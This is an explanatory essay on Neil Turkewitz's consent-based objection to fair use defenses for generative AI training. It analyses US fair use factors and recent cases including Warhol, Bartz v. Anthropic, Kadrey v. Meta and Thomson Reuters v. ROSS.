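# Neil Turkewitz's critique of fair use defenses for generative AI training

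## Turkewitz's claim about consent, and how US fair use works

Generative AI systems produce text, images, music and video that resemble human work. Developers train these systems by running a model over many works and adjusting its internal numbers, which requires copying the works. Most of the works are under copyright, and developers have often copied them without asking or paying anyone. When owners sue in the United States, the usual defense is fair use under section 107 of the Copyright Act (17 U.S.C. § 107), which allows some copying without permission, depending on how a court weighs four factors. Kupferschmid (2026) wrote in *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone* that there were over 100 copyright cases against AI companies, with fair use at issue in most of them.

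Neil Turkewitz, a copyright advocate from the American record industry, rejects the fair use defense for the bulk copying of creative work. He argues that creators' consent comes first, and that the cost of seeking it does not excuse a company from doing so. His position combines a moral claim about how companies should treat artists with a legal claim about what a statute permits. The two claims need different kinds of support, but much of the public argument over AI and copyright fails to separate them.

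### Career and writings

Turkewitz worked for 29 or 30 years at the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the trade body of the US record labels, and left in 2016 as executive vice president, international. Sherman (2016), then the RIAA's chairman, gave the figure of 29 years in *A Tribute To RIAA's Neil Turkewitz And An Extraordinary Career*. Manne (2016) gave 30 in *Truth on the Market welcomes our newest blogger, Neil Turkewitz*, which announced Turkewitz's next job as senior policy counsel at the International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank. The center's *Neil Turkewitz* profile lists him as president of Turkewitz Consulting Group and a member of the Artist Rights Alliance, an advocacy group for musicians.

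Much of Turkewitz's work at the RIAA was on treaties. He helped negotiate TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, and helped develop the WIPO Internet Treaties, which adapted copyright to digital networks. He also advised the US Commerce Department and the US Trade Representative as vice chairman of an industry committee. He now publishes essays on Medium and shorter posts on Bluesky. Article 13 of TRIPS allows exceptions to copyright only in "certain special cases" that do not conflict with a work's normal exploitation. US fair use has no closed list of permitted purposes, which makes it an unusually open exception by that standard.

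### The cost of asking

In October 2025 Turkewitz objected to treating consent as "friction", a word that technology companies use for anything that slows a process down. If consent comes first, the difficulty of contacting ten million owners makes a dataset expensive but doesn't entitle a developer to use it for free.

Lemley and Casey (2021) gave the best-known answer in *Fair Learning*, before ChatGPT was released. A training set of millions of examples almost always requires copying many more millions of images, recordings or texts, nearly all of them under copyright. No developer could clear the rights to that many works one at a time. They argue that a successful copyright claim would therefore prevent the use altogether, at least until a legislature steps in, rather than get the owners paid.

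Groups allied with Turkewitz dispute the premise that developers cannot reasonably license works one by one. The Copyright Alliance (2023), a copyright owners' advocacy organization led by Kupferschmid, challenged it in reply comments to the US Copyright Office. The Association of American Publishers took the same side in its *Reply Comments* (2023), urging developers to seek consent.

Part of this dispute is about whether licensing can work at the scale of a training set, a factual question that events can settle. Deals with a few large catalogs would help the publishers' case but would be little evidence that licensing can work for an illustrator with a personal website. The rest is about what a right is for. Lemley and Casey count it as a failure if nobody gets paid and nobody trains. Someone who thinks consent comes first may accept that result, because they think the right to refuse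 is worth having even if every owner uses it.

US copyright law does not always require the owner's consent. Since 1909, Congress has allowed anyone to record a song without the songwriter's approval, for a fee at a fixed rate, once the song's owner has released a recording of it. A similar license for AI training would answer Lemley and Casey's worry about scale, but it would not satisfy someone who cares mainly about consent rather than payment.

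### Sora and controls after training

OpenAI's Sora app generates short videos from written prompts. According to VICE's *Sora App Blowback Causes OpenAI to Backtrack*, creators at first had to opt out if they did not want their work to appear in users' videos. On October 3, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, changed course and promised rights holders "more granular control". Turkewitz posted that month that controls applied after training will not work.

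Turkewitz's claim about consent is worth taking seriously partly because of how training works. Training spreads the influence of any one work over a very large number of the model's internal values. *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2025), a background paper by staff of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee and Senate Judiciary Committee for a joint hearing, concluded that there appears to be no practical way to take a specific work out of a trained model. A company can refuse prompts that name a character or screen the finished video, but both leave the model unchanged, and a user who finds a new wording may still get the character. An owner who opts out after training therefore gets a filter on the output of a model that has already been trained on copies of the work.

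That supports Turkewitz more on removal than on filters, because the staff's point is about what the model contains, not how often screening fails. A filter that misses one attempt in a thousand has not strictly "held", but it has stopped most of the copies that would compete with the original, and a court assessing harm to the owner's market could reasonably count that in the company's favor.

The choice between opt-in and opt-out also matters. The Brookings essay *The case for consent in the AI data gold rush* contrasts AI developers, who still rely on assumed consent, with other fields, where ideas of consent have evolved. Under an opt-out rule, the creator has to find out that the system exists, learn that it contains the work, and object. Turkewitz's complaint about friction applies with some force here, because an opt-out shifts the friction to the creator instead of removing it.

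### Where training makes copies

For copyright purposes, training on a work involves several acts, and a developer may have a good defense for one and a poor defense for another.

Developers first collect training data. Automated crawlers download web pages, often by way of Common Crawl, a public archive of more than 300 billion pages. Developers have also scanned printed books and downloaded pirated ones, and every download, whether of a web page or a book, makes a copy.

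Engineers then store the material and prepare it. They filter it, remove duplicates, strip out authors' names, and break the rest into tokens, which are small units such as syllables or pixels that a computer can represent as numbers. They have reason to keep the result, since they may want to clean it further or train on it again.

Next, in the training run, the software shows the model a sequence of tokens, has it predict the next one, measures the error, and adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) so that the next prediction is slightly better. According to the two California committees, OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens this way, adjusting 1.8 trillion parameters on about 25,000 chips for nearly 100 days, at an estimated cost of $63 million.

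The trained model may or may not contain further copies. *There Is No 'Right to Train'*, a post on The Trichordist, a blog that campaigns for artists' rights, describes training as storing expressive works inside the model. The California staff describe a model as encoding abstract patterns, but add that it can memorize distinctive or often repeated passages and reproduce them verbatim. The staff's account better fits the figures for GPT-4, which had about seven tokens of training text for each parameter. That is too much text for the model to store in full, though it had ample room to store some of it word for word. Finding out whether a model holds a copy of a particular book therefore requires testing it for that book.

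The two sides agree more about the early stages than their rhetoric suggests. The Copyright Alliance (2023), in its opening comments to the Copyright Office, included scraping and curation in what it called the ingestion stage. Engine Advocacy, which represents startups and is not allied with the record labels, told the US Patent and Trademark Office that unauthorized copying during data gathering could be infringement, depending on whether the material is protected and whether the use is fair. The office's 2020 report on the public comments it received also left the question open, saying that training may violate the owner's right of reproduction and may or may not be fair use.

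Courts have begun to rule on each stage separately. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a federal judge in California found that copying for training was fair use, but refused to extend that finding to pirated books the company had kept in a permanent library.

### The four factors

A copyright lawyer takes the questions in a fixed order, which New Media Rights, a legal services organization, followed in its own comments on ChatGPT. Does copyright protect the material at all? Did the developer do something that only the owner may do, such as make a copy? If so, was the use fair? Section 107 gives courts four factors for answering that last question:

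1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. Courts ask here whether the use is transformative, meaning that it has a further purpose or different character from the original's. The Supreme Court revised its reading of this factor in *Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023).
2. The nature of the work. A novel or a song gets stronger protection than a directory.
3. How much of the work the user took, and how important that part was. Training usually takes whole works. That is a point against the developer but not a fatal one: in *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015) a federal appeals court accepted the scanning of entire books to build a search tool.
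4. The effect on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), the Supreme Court treated fair use as an affirmative defense, so a copyright owner has to show ownership and copying, and the developer then has to show that the copying was fair. Nobody has many years of data on how generative AI affects sales of novels or stock photographs. In principle, this lack of data should hurt the developer more than the author, because the developer has the burden of proving fair use.

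Courts decide fair use case by case because Congress wrote the statute that way. The statute doesn't list exempt technologies, and its wording ("shall include") lets courts consider more than the four factors it names. The Supreme Court has told judges to weigh the factors together in light of copyright's purposes. Two developers could train similar models and get different rulings because one bought its books and the other pirated them, or because one sells a legal research tool and the other a tool for writing thrillers.

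*The Trichordist* denies that there is a "right to train" because courts decide fair use case by case, and this reading of the statute is correct. A court that excuses one company's training has not given the whole industry permission. But the same logic limits the critics, because a judge deciding one case on its facts cannot hold that fair use never covers training without consent. If one developer lost, the next could still argue that its own facts were better.

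### What lack of consent proves

Someone who objects to unlicensed training may be claiming that it is wrong, that it involves copying that the law reserves to the owner, or that fair use does not excuse that copying. A person can hold one of these views without the others. They might think that scraping artists' portfolios is wrong but legal, or that a developer broke the law by copying a manual whose author did not mind.

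*Can GenAI companies train their systems on images, text, code*, a guide from the training-data research project Knowing Machines, says companies can "probably" train without permission, because a fair use is legal even without consent, credit or compensation. The guide reaches this answer even though it accepts each premise of the intuitive argument that you can forbid training, namely that you own the copyright, that copyright gives you control over copying, and that training copies your work.

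Therefore, even if it is wrong to use a work without consent, that alone cannot establish that fair use fails. If every use needed permission, section 107 would serve no purpose. In *Campbell*, the rap group 2 Live Crew had asked to use Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman" and released its parody even though the publisher refused. The Court did not hold the refusal against the group, writing that if a use is otherwise fair, "no permission need be sought or granted."

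Consent can still enter the analysis in other ways, including through the user's conduct. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), the Supreme Court counted it against a magazine that it had knowingly used a stolen manuscript of Gerald Ford's memoirs. Bad faith has been losing importance, however, and in *Google v. Oracle* (2021) the Court doubted whether it has any role in fair use.

In *Harper & Row*, the Supreme Court also considered whether the user stood to profit "without paying the customary price", so where a market for licenses exists, a developer who bypasses it may be causing a loss that counts under the fourth factor. This is probably the most promising legal basis for Turkewitz's argument, but it shifts the complaint from missing consent to lost license fees. That claim is weakest for artists who would never license their work at any price, even though they have the strongest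 complaint about consent.

The Yale Law Journal essay *ARTificial* separates the ethical questions about AI training from the legal ones and questions whether copyright is the right policy tool for either. Lemley and Casey worry about some abuses of machine learning, but they also doubt that copyright is the right tool for addressing such abuses. If consent is the goal, a statute requiring it would be more direct than a series of rulings under section 107.

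Mike Masnick raised a different objection in September 2026 on Techdirt's *fair use* page, while endorsing a Justice Department brief that backs OpenAI against *The New York Times*. He argued that a ruling that training is not fair use would also endanger search engines, book scanning, reverse engineering and text mining for research, all of which depend on copying without permission. This is a good argument against any rule that makes consent decisive, but it is weaker against a narrower ruling on generative AI, because a court that decides case by case can consider the purpose of the copying and reach different conclusions about a search engine and a model that writes novels.

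## Whether AI training is transformative after Warhol v. Goldsmith

The first fair use factor, the purpose of the copying, largely determines whether a court treats a search engine differently from a model that writes novels. Since the 1990s, courts have mostly judged that factor by asking whether the use is transformative. The Supreme Court narrowed the concept of transformative use in 2023 in Warhol v. Goldsmith, a dispute over a magazine cover, and critics of the fair use defense now base much of their legal argument on that decision.

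### From Campbell to Google Books

Pierre Leval, then a trial judge in New York, proposed the idea of transformative use in a 1990 law review article. The Supreme Court adopted it four years later in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music*, the case about 2 Live Crew's parody. The Court contrasted a transformative use with one that merely replaces the original, and added that the more transformative a use is, the less it matters that the user makes money from it.

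The Court also explained why parody has a better claim to fair use than satire. A parodist has to borrow from a song to mock it, but a satirist who takes a famous tune to make fun of something else could have used a different one, and may only want "to avoid the drudgery in working up something fresh."

Lower courts applied the idea to art and to technology. *Roundtable on Warhol v. Goldsmith* describes the art cases as disputes over whether artists such as Jeff Koons and Richard Prince had given their source a new meaning or message. The leading technology case was *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), known as Google Books. Google had scanned more than 20 million books without asking the authors, so that people could search the text and see a few short snippets around each result. Leval, by then an appeals judge, wrote the opinion finding this fair because the search tool gave people information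 about books and the snippets were too short to replace them. Google also offered a tool that charted how often a word appeared in print over the centuries. That is perhaps the closest the case came to AI training, since Google was copying whole books to extract statistics about language.

According to Lunney, some appeals courts read transformative use broadly, while others read it narrowly or rejected it outright. Part of the difficulty was that the Copyright Act also gives owners control over adaptations. A film of a novel adds a great deal of new expression, so if new expression were enough to make a use transformative, studios could adapt novels without paying the novelists. Balganesh and Menell (2024), in *Going “Beyond” Mere Transformation*, treat *Warhol* as the Supreme Court's attempt to reconcile transformative use with the adaptation right.

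### The Warhol decision

Lynn Goldsmith photographed the musician Prince in 1981. Three years later, *Vanity Fair* paid her $400 to let an artist use the portrait as the reference for one illustration that would run once. The artist, Andy Warhol, made the illustration and then fifteen more works from the same photograph. When Prince died in 2016, the magazine's owner, Condé Nast, paid the Andy Warhol Foundation $10,000 to put one of those additional works, *Orange Prince*, on the cover of a tribute issue. Goldsmith received no fee or credit. According to Park (2025), she learned of the series only when she saw that cover.

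The Warhol Foundation sued first, in 2017, asking for a declaration that the series did not infringe Goldsmith's copyright or was fair use. The trial judge found the whole series transformative, and the appeals court reversed. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the only question left was whether the first fair use factor favored the foundation's commercial license to Condé Nast. The Illusion of More's *New Guidance on “Transformative” Use in AWF v. Goldsmith* quotes that question.

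Seven of the nine justices said no. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote for them that the photograph and the silkscreen had substantially the same purpose in that setting, since both were portraits of Prince for magazine stories about him. The foundation had argued that Warhol was commenting on the dehumanizing effects of celebrity. *Putting the Use Back in Fair Use*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, explains that the Court found this commentary had "no critical bearing on" Goldsmith's photograph. When a commercial use has a purpose that close to the original's, the user needs another justification for the copying, such as that it was reasonably necessary to achieve a new purpose.

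The Court judged only the license and offered no opinion on whether Warhol had been entitled to make or sell the silkscreens. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote in a concurrence that showing the same image in a nonprofit museum might well be fair. Whether a copy is fair can therefore depend on the purpose it is used for.

Footnote 18 of *Warhol* matters most for technology companies. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Court found it fair for Google to copy part of the Java programming language's code to build Android, its phone software. In the footnote, the Court warns against reading that case to mean that any innovative use is "thereby transformative."

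### The argument against training

Critics of the fair use defense apply *Warhol* to generative AI in four steps:

1. A court should ask what a particular use is for, however inventive it may be.
2. Developers train generative models so that the models will produce text, images and music.
3. People use that output for the same purposes as the works in the training set: to read, look at and listen to.
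4. Training is therefore weakly transformative or not transformative at all, and a commercial developer needs a separate justification for copying.

This argument starts from a sound reading of *Warhol*, but that reading leaves open what counts as the "particular use". The foundation's license was a single transaction over one picture. A developer copies a book for training once, and the resulting model may then be used for tasks as different as writing a love poem and fixing a spreadsheet. Each side describes the use in the way that suits it. When record labels sued the maker of the music generator Udio, the company said it used recordings as data from which to identify patterns in musical styles. A critic would say it was using songs to make other songs. The critic's description is closer to the Court's method in *Warhol*, because the justices focused on how the picture was used on a magazine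 cover much more than on how Warhol had made it.

### What developers train models for

*Generative AI's Illusory Case for Fair Use* (2025), by Charlesworth, a former general counsel of the US Copyright Office, makes the most careful argument that developers want the expression in the works they copy. Charlesworth argues that the earlier technology cases all involved copying for a functional purpose, such as searching, indexing or making programs work together. The companies in those cases didn't want the prose for its own sake, but a company building a model that writes does, because the model has to learn how good writers put sentences together. Charlesworth points out that even Lemley and Casey, who favor a broad right to train, thought it a "tougher" question when someone trains a system to make a song in the style of Ariana Grande.

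Edward Lee, a law professor, replies that building a new technology is itself a further purpose. A novelist writes a book for people to read, but an engineer copies it to build a machine that can handle language, whatever customers later do with the machine. Lee argues from the history of training, which supports him, since university researchers were training models on copyrighted material long before anyone sold a chatbot. Academics built ImageNet, which did much to start the modern boom in image recognition, from millions of pictures they gathered from the web. Section 107 also lists research as an example of a fair purpose. But after *Warhol*, a company selling subscriptions can't simply claim a university's research purpose, even if its engineers run the same procedure on the same pictures.

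Lee's position has had more success in court than the critics'. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. It had also bought millions of printed books, scanned them and destroyed the originals. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled for Anthropic on training, which he called "exceedingly transformative". He also allowed the company to replace its purchased books with scans. He did not excuse the pirated library, because Anthropic had taken those books instead of buying them and had kept them whether or not it trained on them. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, another judge in the same district also called training highly transformative.

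Alsup ranked the technology "among the most transformative" that people alive today are likely to see. The copyright blog Copyhype objects that this confuses the everyday sense of "transformative" with the legal one, and footnote 18 supports the objection. An invention can change the world even if its inventor had no right to copy the material used to make it.

But Alsup had other grounds. The plaintiffs did not claim that Claude had ever given a user an infringing copy of their books, so the copying he considered stayed inside the company and the output was, on the record before him, new. He also asked what each set of copies was for, as *Warhol* requires. The weak point in his reasoning is the level of generality at which he described the purpose of training, because building a language model differs from any novelist's purpose, but supplying people with things to read may not.

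Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over the pirated books, or about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million titles. The settlement ended the case before an appeals court could review the ruling on training. It is poor evidence that training without consent is unlawful, since the judge had already ruled for Anthropic on that point and only the piracy claims remained for trial.

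### Whether output serves the same purpose

The claim that AI output serves the same purposes as the training works is true of only some products. It fits a music generator well, because the company trains on songs and sells songs to people who might otherwise have paid for recorded music. But someone who asks a general chatbot for help with a tax form is not using it the way anyone uses a novel, even if thousands of novels helped make the model fluent. Critics can answer that the same chatbot will also write a thriller on request, and that a company shouldn't escape responsibility for one purpose by having many. That seems right, but the result is then mixed, and a court has to weigh how much the product's uses overlap with those of the original works.

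In October 2026, the Copyright Alliance filed an amicus brief, which lets a non-party inform the court, in the combined lawsuits against OpenAI in New York. The group maintains that training has no transformative purpose, that *Warhol* significantly undermines the fair use rulings on which OpenAI relies, and that *Bartz* doesn't help the company either. The claim about older rulings goes too far if it includes Google Books, which the *Warhol* majority cited with approval. The group's attempt to distinguish that case on its facts is stronger, because Google's search tool provided information about books and did not write any.

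### Whether the copying has another justification

Even if training shares the originals' purpose, the developer can still try to justify it. Copyhype argues that a transformative use has to "relate back" to the work, by commenting on it or by producing new information about it. Parody, book search, image search and software that checks student essays for plagiarism all do this. A generative model does not, since it never points to the works behind its output and usually can't identify which of them mattered. Copyhype adds that no single training work is necessary. The developer could swap one novel for another and get much the same model, much as a satirist could have used a different tune.

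This explains many of the cases, but it doesn't fit the software cases well. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), a game maker copied Sega's code to learn how to make its own cartridges run on Sega's console. The court found that fair, although the new games neither commented on Sega's games nor gave players any information about them. *Google v. Oracle* is similar. Need justified the copying in both cases, because a program can't work with another program unless it matches the other's interface.

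The point that works are interchangeable also helps the critics less when the question is need. A developer would say that it needs a very large collection of books, even if it may not need any one of them. An author would reply that a company that can do without any particular book can also accept a refusal from any particular author. This reply is close to Turkewitz's view of consent, and it works as long as enough other authors agree.

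### Thomson Reuters v. ROSS in both courts

*Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* is a useful test of both readings because ROSS used a new technology, trained AI on copied material, and never showed that material to its users. ROSS wanted lawyers to be able to search case law by asking questions in ordinary language. It asked to license material from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal database, but Thomson Reuters refused because ROSS was a competitor.

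ROSS then paid a contractor for about 25,000 training memos. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, which the contractor graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The memo writers based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that its editors place above each opinion. The finished tool answered questions with passages from roughly ten million public-domain judicial opinions and did not generate text of its own.

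In a February 2025 District of Delaware opinion, Judge Stephanos Bibas reversed his 2023 decision to leave fair use to a jury and ruled for Thomson Reuters over 2,243 headnotes. According to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides That Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use*, he found no further purpose because ROSS was using the headnotes to build a research tool that would compete with Westlaw. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, found this puzzling, since Bibas also accepted that ROSS's output did not replicate the headnotes. Sag's objection is serious, because it is hard to say that users are getting a substitute for expression they never see.

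The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the ruling on September 29, 2026. Law360 reported in *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* that this was the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. In the court's opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the case "no more than an ordinary copyright case" in which ROSS used the headnotes "for a highly similar purpose". ROSS had run advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw, and some law firms had switched.

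*Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) details the court's reasoning. ROSS argued that Westlaw shows headnotes to lawyers, while ROSS only fed them to a machine. The judges accepted that this was arguably a slight difference, but they focused on the machine's purpose. Both Westlaw and ROSS used headnotes to help people find relevant law, which made ROSS's use "minimally transformative, at best." The judges distinguished Google Books because Google's tool could send readers to the books, whereas ROSS meant to replace Westlaw. They distinguished the software cases because ROSS could have written its questions from the free opinions but used the headnotes to save effort. The court wrote, "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying."

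This weakens the broad form of Lee's argument, because ROSS had built a new technology and the Third Circuit did not consider that enough. Five months earlier, the same court had found that UpCodes, a searchable database of building codes, was probably making fair use of technical standards that it republished word for word, so the court's view of ROSS need not reflect hostility to technology or copying. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* explains that UpCodes had the distinct purpose of telling people what the law is. ROSS's lawyer relied on that case at argument but conceded that "at some level" ROSS and Westlaw were the same to a user.

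The copyright owners refused permission in both *Campbell* and ROSS, but the outcomes differed because of the purpose of each use. 2 Live Crew's parody had a purpose that the original song did not, while ROSS's search tool had nearly the same purpose as Westlaw.

Commentators already disagree about how far the reasoning reaches. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, reads it as a warning for the whole industry. In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Authors Alliance calls the decision a disservice to fair use and also attacks it on a separate ground, merger, the rule that nobody can own a phrase when there are only a few ways to state the idea. The court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported. Its ruling also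 does not bind the judges in New York and California who are hearing most of the large generative AI cases.

A generative AI developer's fair use defense is weaker than ROSS's in one respect, because ROSS's tool gave users only public court opinions, while a model that writes fiction gives them the kind of work that novelists sell. It is stronger in another respect, because a general model has many uses and ROSS's tool had one. The developer may also have a better argument that it needed to copy protected work. ROSS had ten million free opinions to work from, but a company that wants its model to write good modern prose may not find enough of it in the public domain. That company would still have to explain why it needed to copy the books without paying for a license.

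## Competition from AI output and lost licensing income

Whether training without a license counts against a developer depends mostly on the fourth fair use factor, market harm. The Supreme Court has twice called this the most important factor. Even if a court finds the use transformative, the developer can still lose the case if the copying reduces authors' earnings enough.

### Three kinds of loss

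Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California distinguished three kinds of market harm in his *Kadrey v. Meta* ruling, *Order Denying the Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025). The U.S. Copyright Office had made much the same distinctions a month earlier in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025).

Market substitution happens when people use a model's copy or near-copy of a particular work instead of buying the original. Market dilution happens when AI output floods the market for a kind of work, such as romance novels, and takes sales from human authors without copying their books. Lost licensing income is what the copyright owner could have charged the developer for permission to train on the work.

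Suppose an illustrator earns $60,000 a year from 100 commissions at $600 each. A company trains an image model on 400 of the illustrator's pictures, along with millions of others, and releases it. The next year, the illustrator gets only 60 commissions at the same price, so their income falls by $24,000.

| Loss (invented figures) | Amount | Theory that counts it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 clients wanted a new version of an existing picture and got a near copy from the model | $1,200 | Market substitution |
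| 15 clients used AI pictures that copy nothing, but that the model could make only because it trained on copyrighted art | $9,000 | Market dilution |
| 10 clients used AI pictures that a model trained on public-domain art could also have made | $6,000 | None |
| 13 clients left for reasons unrelated to AI | $7,800 | None |
| The company never paid to train on 400 pictures, at $5 each | $2,000 | Lost licensing income |

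A court that counted only substitution would find a loss of $1,200, or 5% of the drop in the illustrator's income. Adding dilution brings the figure to $10,200. The license fees are separate, and the illustrator could claim them even without having lost any jobs to the model.

Chhabria's approach excludes the 10 clients in the third row because he compares the market with one in which developers trained without copyrighted works, rather than one with no AI. In practice, the illustrator would see only 40 missing jobs and would need an expert to estimate the rest.

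The example also shows two weaknesses in the dilution theory. First, the model would be about as good without these 400 pictures, so the illustrator's own work caused almost none of the $9,000. The theory therefore works only if a court considers what happens when developers copy everyone's work. *Campbell* supports that approach, because the Supreme Court considered the harm if such conduct became "unrestricted and widespread." Second, a commission pays for a picture that doesn't exist yet, while section 107 refers to the market for the copied work. A court could accept dilution for falling sales of existing prints and still exclude most lost commissions.

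### The argument for counting all three

After receiving more than 10,000 public comments, the Copyright Office, which advises Congress, concluded that all three harms can count. It acknowledged that dilution was "uncharted territory" but noted that the statute refers to any "effect" on the potential market. If thousands of AI-generated romance novels go on sale, readers will probably buy fewer of the human-written novels the model trained on, and will have more trouble finding them. The office also counted output that imitates an artist's style, although copyright doesn't protect style by itself.

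Its example from music is less persuasive. Prosecutors charged a man who had collected more than $10 million in royalties by fraudulently streaming thousands of AI-generated songs. That money came out of other musicians' royalties, but they lost it because of fraud, not because listeners preferred the AI songs.

The Copyright Alliance told the office that the harm often falls on a creator's whole body of work, or on the market more broadly, and that this weakens the incentive to create. Its October 2026 brief in the OpenAI litigation adds that "robust" markets for training licenses already exist. Together, these points make a strong argument. Copyright is meant to give people a reason to make new work, and a novelist has less reason to write when sales fall, whether or not the competing book copied a paragraph. The developer used the novelist's book to build the competing product, could have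 paid for it, and has the burden of proving that the copying was fair.

The Copyright Office expects noncommercial research that reproduces none of the works to be fair use. It expects the defense to fail for a company that copies from pirate sites to produce competing material when it could reasonably have bought a license. It places many uses somewhere between these two cases.

The office released the report on May 9, 2025, as a "pre-publication version", and the Trump administration promptly tried to remove the office's head, Shira Perlmutter. On June 30, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to block an order that keeps Perlmutter in the job while the dispute continues. Lowenstein Sandler's *SCOTUS Ruling Re-Opens the Door on the Copyright Office’s AI Training Report* (2026) noted that the office had still not issued a final version, and that even a final version would not bind any court.

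### When an unpaid fee counts as harm

The main objection to counting lost license fees as market harm is that the argument is circular. A court considers market harm, the fourth fair use factor, to decide whether the use was fair. The copyright owner says the harm is the fee the developer didn't pay. But the developer owed that fee only if the use was unfair, which is what the court is trying to decide. Since no one who relies on fair use has paid for a license, the owner would win on the fourth factor every time.

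Courts have dealt with this by limiting which licensing markets count. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), scientists at an oil company had photocopied journal articles for their files. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, counted only those markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed." Publishers already sold photocopying licenses through a clearinghouse, which helped them win.

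Authors Alliance's *Markets Markets Markets (Value!)* (2026) warns against inventing markets under that test. Some copyright owner would be happy to sell a license for each quotation in an academic paper, or charge a fraction of a penny for each thumbnail in a search result. The test excludes such markets only if judges ask whether a market is reasonable as well as whether someone wants to run it.

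The same appeals court added another limit in *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), a case about concert posters reprinted at a small size in a history of the Grateful Dead. It refused to count licensing fees lost on a transformative use as market harm. The licensing argument therefore depends heavily on the first factor. A judge in New York may disregard the market for training licenses, however large it grows, if training is highly transformative, but that market could weigh heavily against the developer if training is only weakly transformative, as ROSS's use of Westlaw was.

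Plenty of evidence shows that developers pay for material. The Copyright Alliance cites OpenAI's 2023 deals with the Associated Press and the German publisher Axel Springer, Amazon's 2025 deal with *The New York Times*, and the major record labels' 2025 deals with the AI music company Klay. According to press reports collected by the Copyright Office, Shutterstock earned $104 million from AI licensing in one year, and the academic publisher Wiley was expected to earn $44 million. Copyhype points out that the plaintiffs in both *Bartz* and *Kadrey* offered evidence of a licensing market, and that the fourth fair use factor also covers harm that has not happened yet.

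But a license can cover more than permission to train. Sag (2026) argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* that deals for access to material, or for avoiding a lawsuit, do not prove that a broader market exists. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), government lawyers who support OpenAI note that publishers could still sell access to paywalled and real-time content even if training were fair use. If courts did rule that way, the price of permission alone should fall to about zero, while fresh or private material would keep its price. The published totals don't break down the payments by what they were for.

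### Licensing at the scale of the web

In *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation*, Sag calls it literally impossible to clear the rights to training data at internet scale. The whole collection is enormously valuable, but any one work adds almost nothing to the model, so finding its owner, agreeing on terms and sending the payment would usually cost more than the permission was worth. People who think licensing can work often point to ASCAP, which collects royalties for songwriters. Sag replies that paying a few million people is different from paying hundreds of millions or billions. If developers split a $1 billion fund among a billion people, each would get a dollar, before subtracting the cost of finding them.

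The Copyright Office partly agrees. It accepts that social media posts, personal blogs and user reviews may be very hard to license, and that where the barriers to licensing cannot be overcome, there is no working market to harm. The disagreement is therefore about books, news, music and stock photographs, where a few companies control large catalogs.

Meta's attempt to license books partly supports each side. The company discussed spending up to $100 million, but individual authors usually held the training rights, some publishers did not reply, and only one offered a price. Meta then downloaded books from LibGen, a pirate library, confirmed that it held most of the books certain publishers had for sale, and stopped negotiating. Licensing was difficult, but Meta gave up when it had a free alternative, so nobody learned whether more time would have solved the problems. Chhabria found it "hard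 to believe" that a market would not develop if developers had to choose between paying for the books and doing without them.

Even a working licensing market might do little for artists. Tech Policy Press' *AI Training, the Licensing Mirage, and Effective Alternatives to Support Creative Workers* argues that individual artists would earn very little from models trained on billions of items. A record label could also train a model on the catalog it already controls and then hire fewer musicians. In the invented example, the illustrator would collect $2,000 in licensing fees but could still lose $9,000 in work to dilution.

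### *Kadrey v. Meta*

Thirteen authors, including Sarah Silverman and Junot Díaz, sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books. Meta had downloaded at least 666 copies of the plaintiffs' works. Judge Chhabria ruled for Meta in June 2025 but spent most of his opinion explaining how later plaintiffs could win.

He rejected the substitution argument because the evidence didn't support it. Meta's expert tried prompts designed to make Llama repeat its training text and never got more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the authors' books, and the authors' own expert did little better. In the Google Books case, users could see scattered snippets adding up to as much as 16% of a book, and the Second Circuit still found no significant harm.

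He also rejected the authors' main argument, that Meta had damaged the market for training licenses. Both sides had argued at length over whether such a market existed, but he called this irrelevant. He reasoned that the authors had no right to the fees because the use was transformative, and that counting the fees as harm would be circular. He did think that developers should generally have to pay for training, but as a consequence of a fair use defense failing, and it would have to fail because of a harm other than lost licensing fees.

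He thought dilution would often be that harm. Someone who buys a romance novel written by a model instead of a person has substituted one for the other, even if the two books share no sentences. Courts had rarely needed to consider this because a single similar book does little damage. But a language model can generate millions of them with a tiny fraction of the time and creativity that the originals took. For the same reason, he dismissed Alsup's comparison of training to teaching schoolchildren to write.

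Meta relied on *Sega*, but Chhabria answered that the competing games in that case gained nothing from the creative expression in Sega's code, whereas training on well-written books improves Llama's writing.

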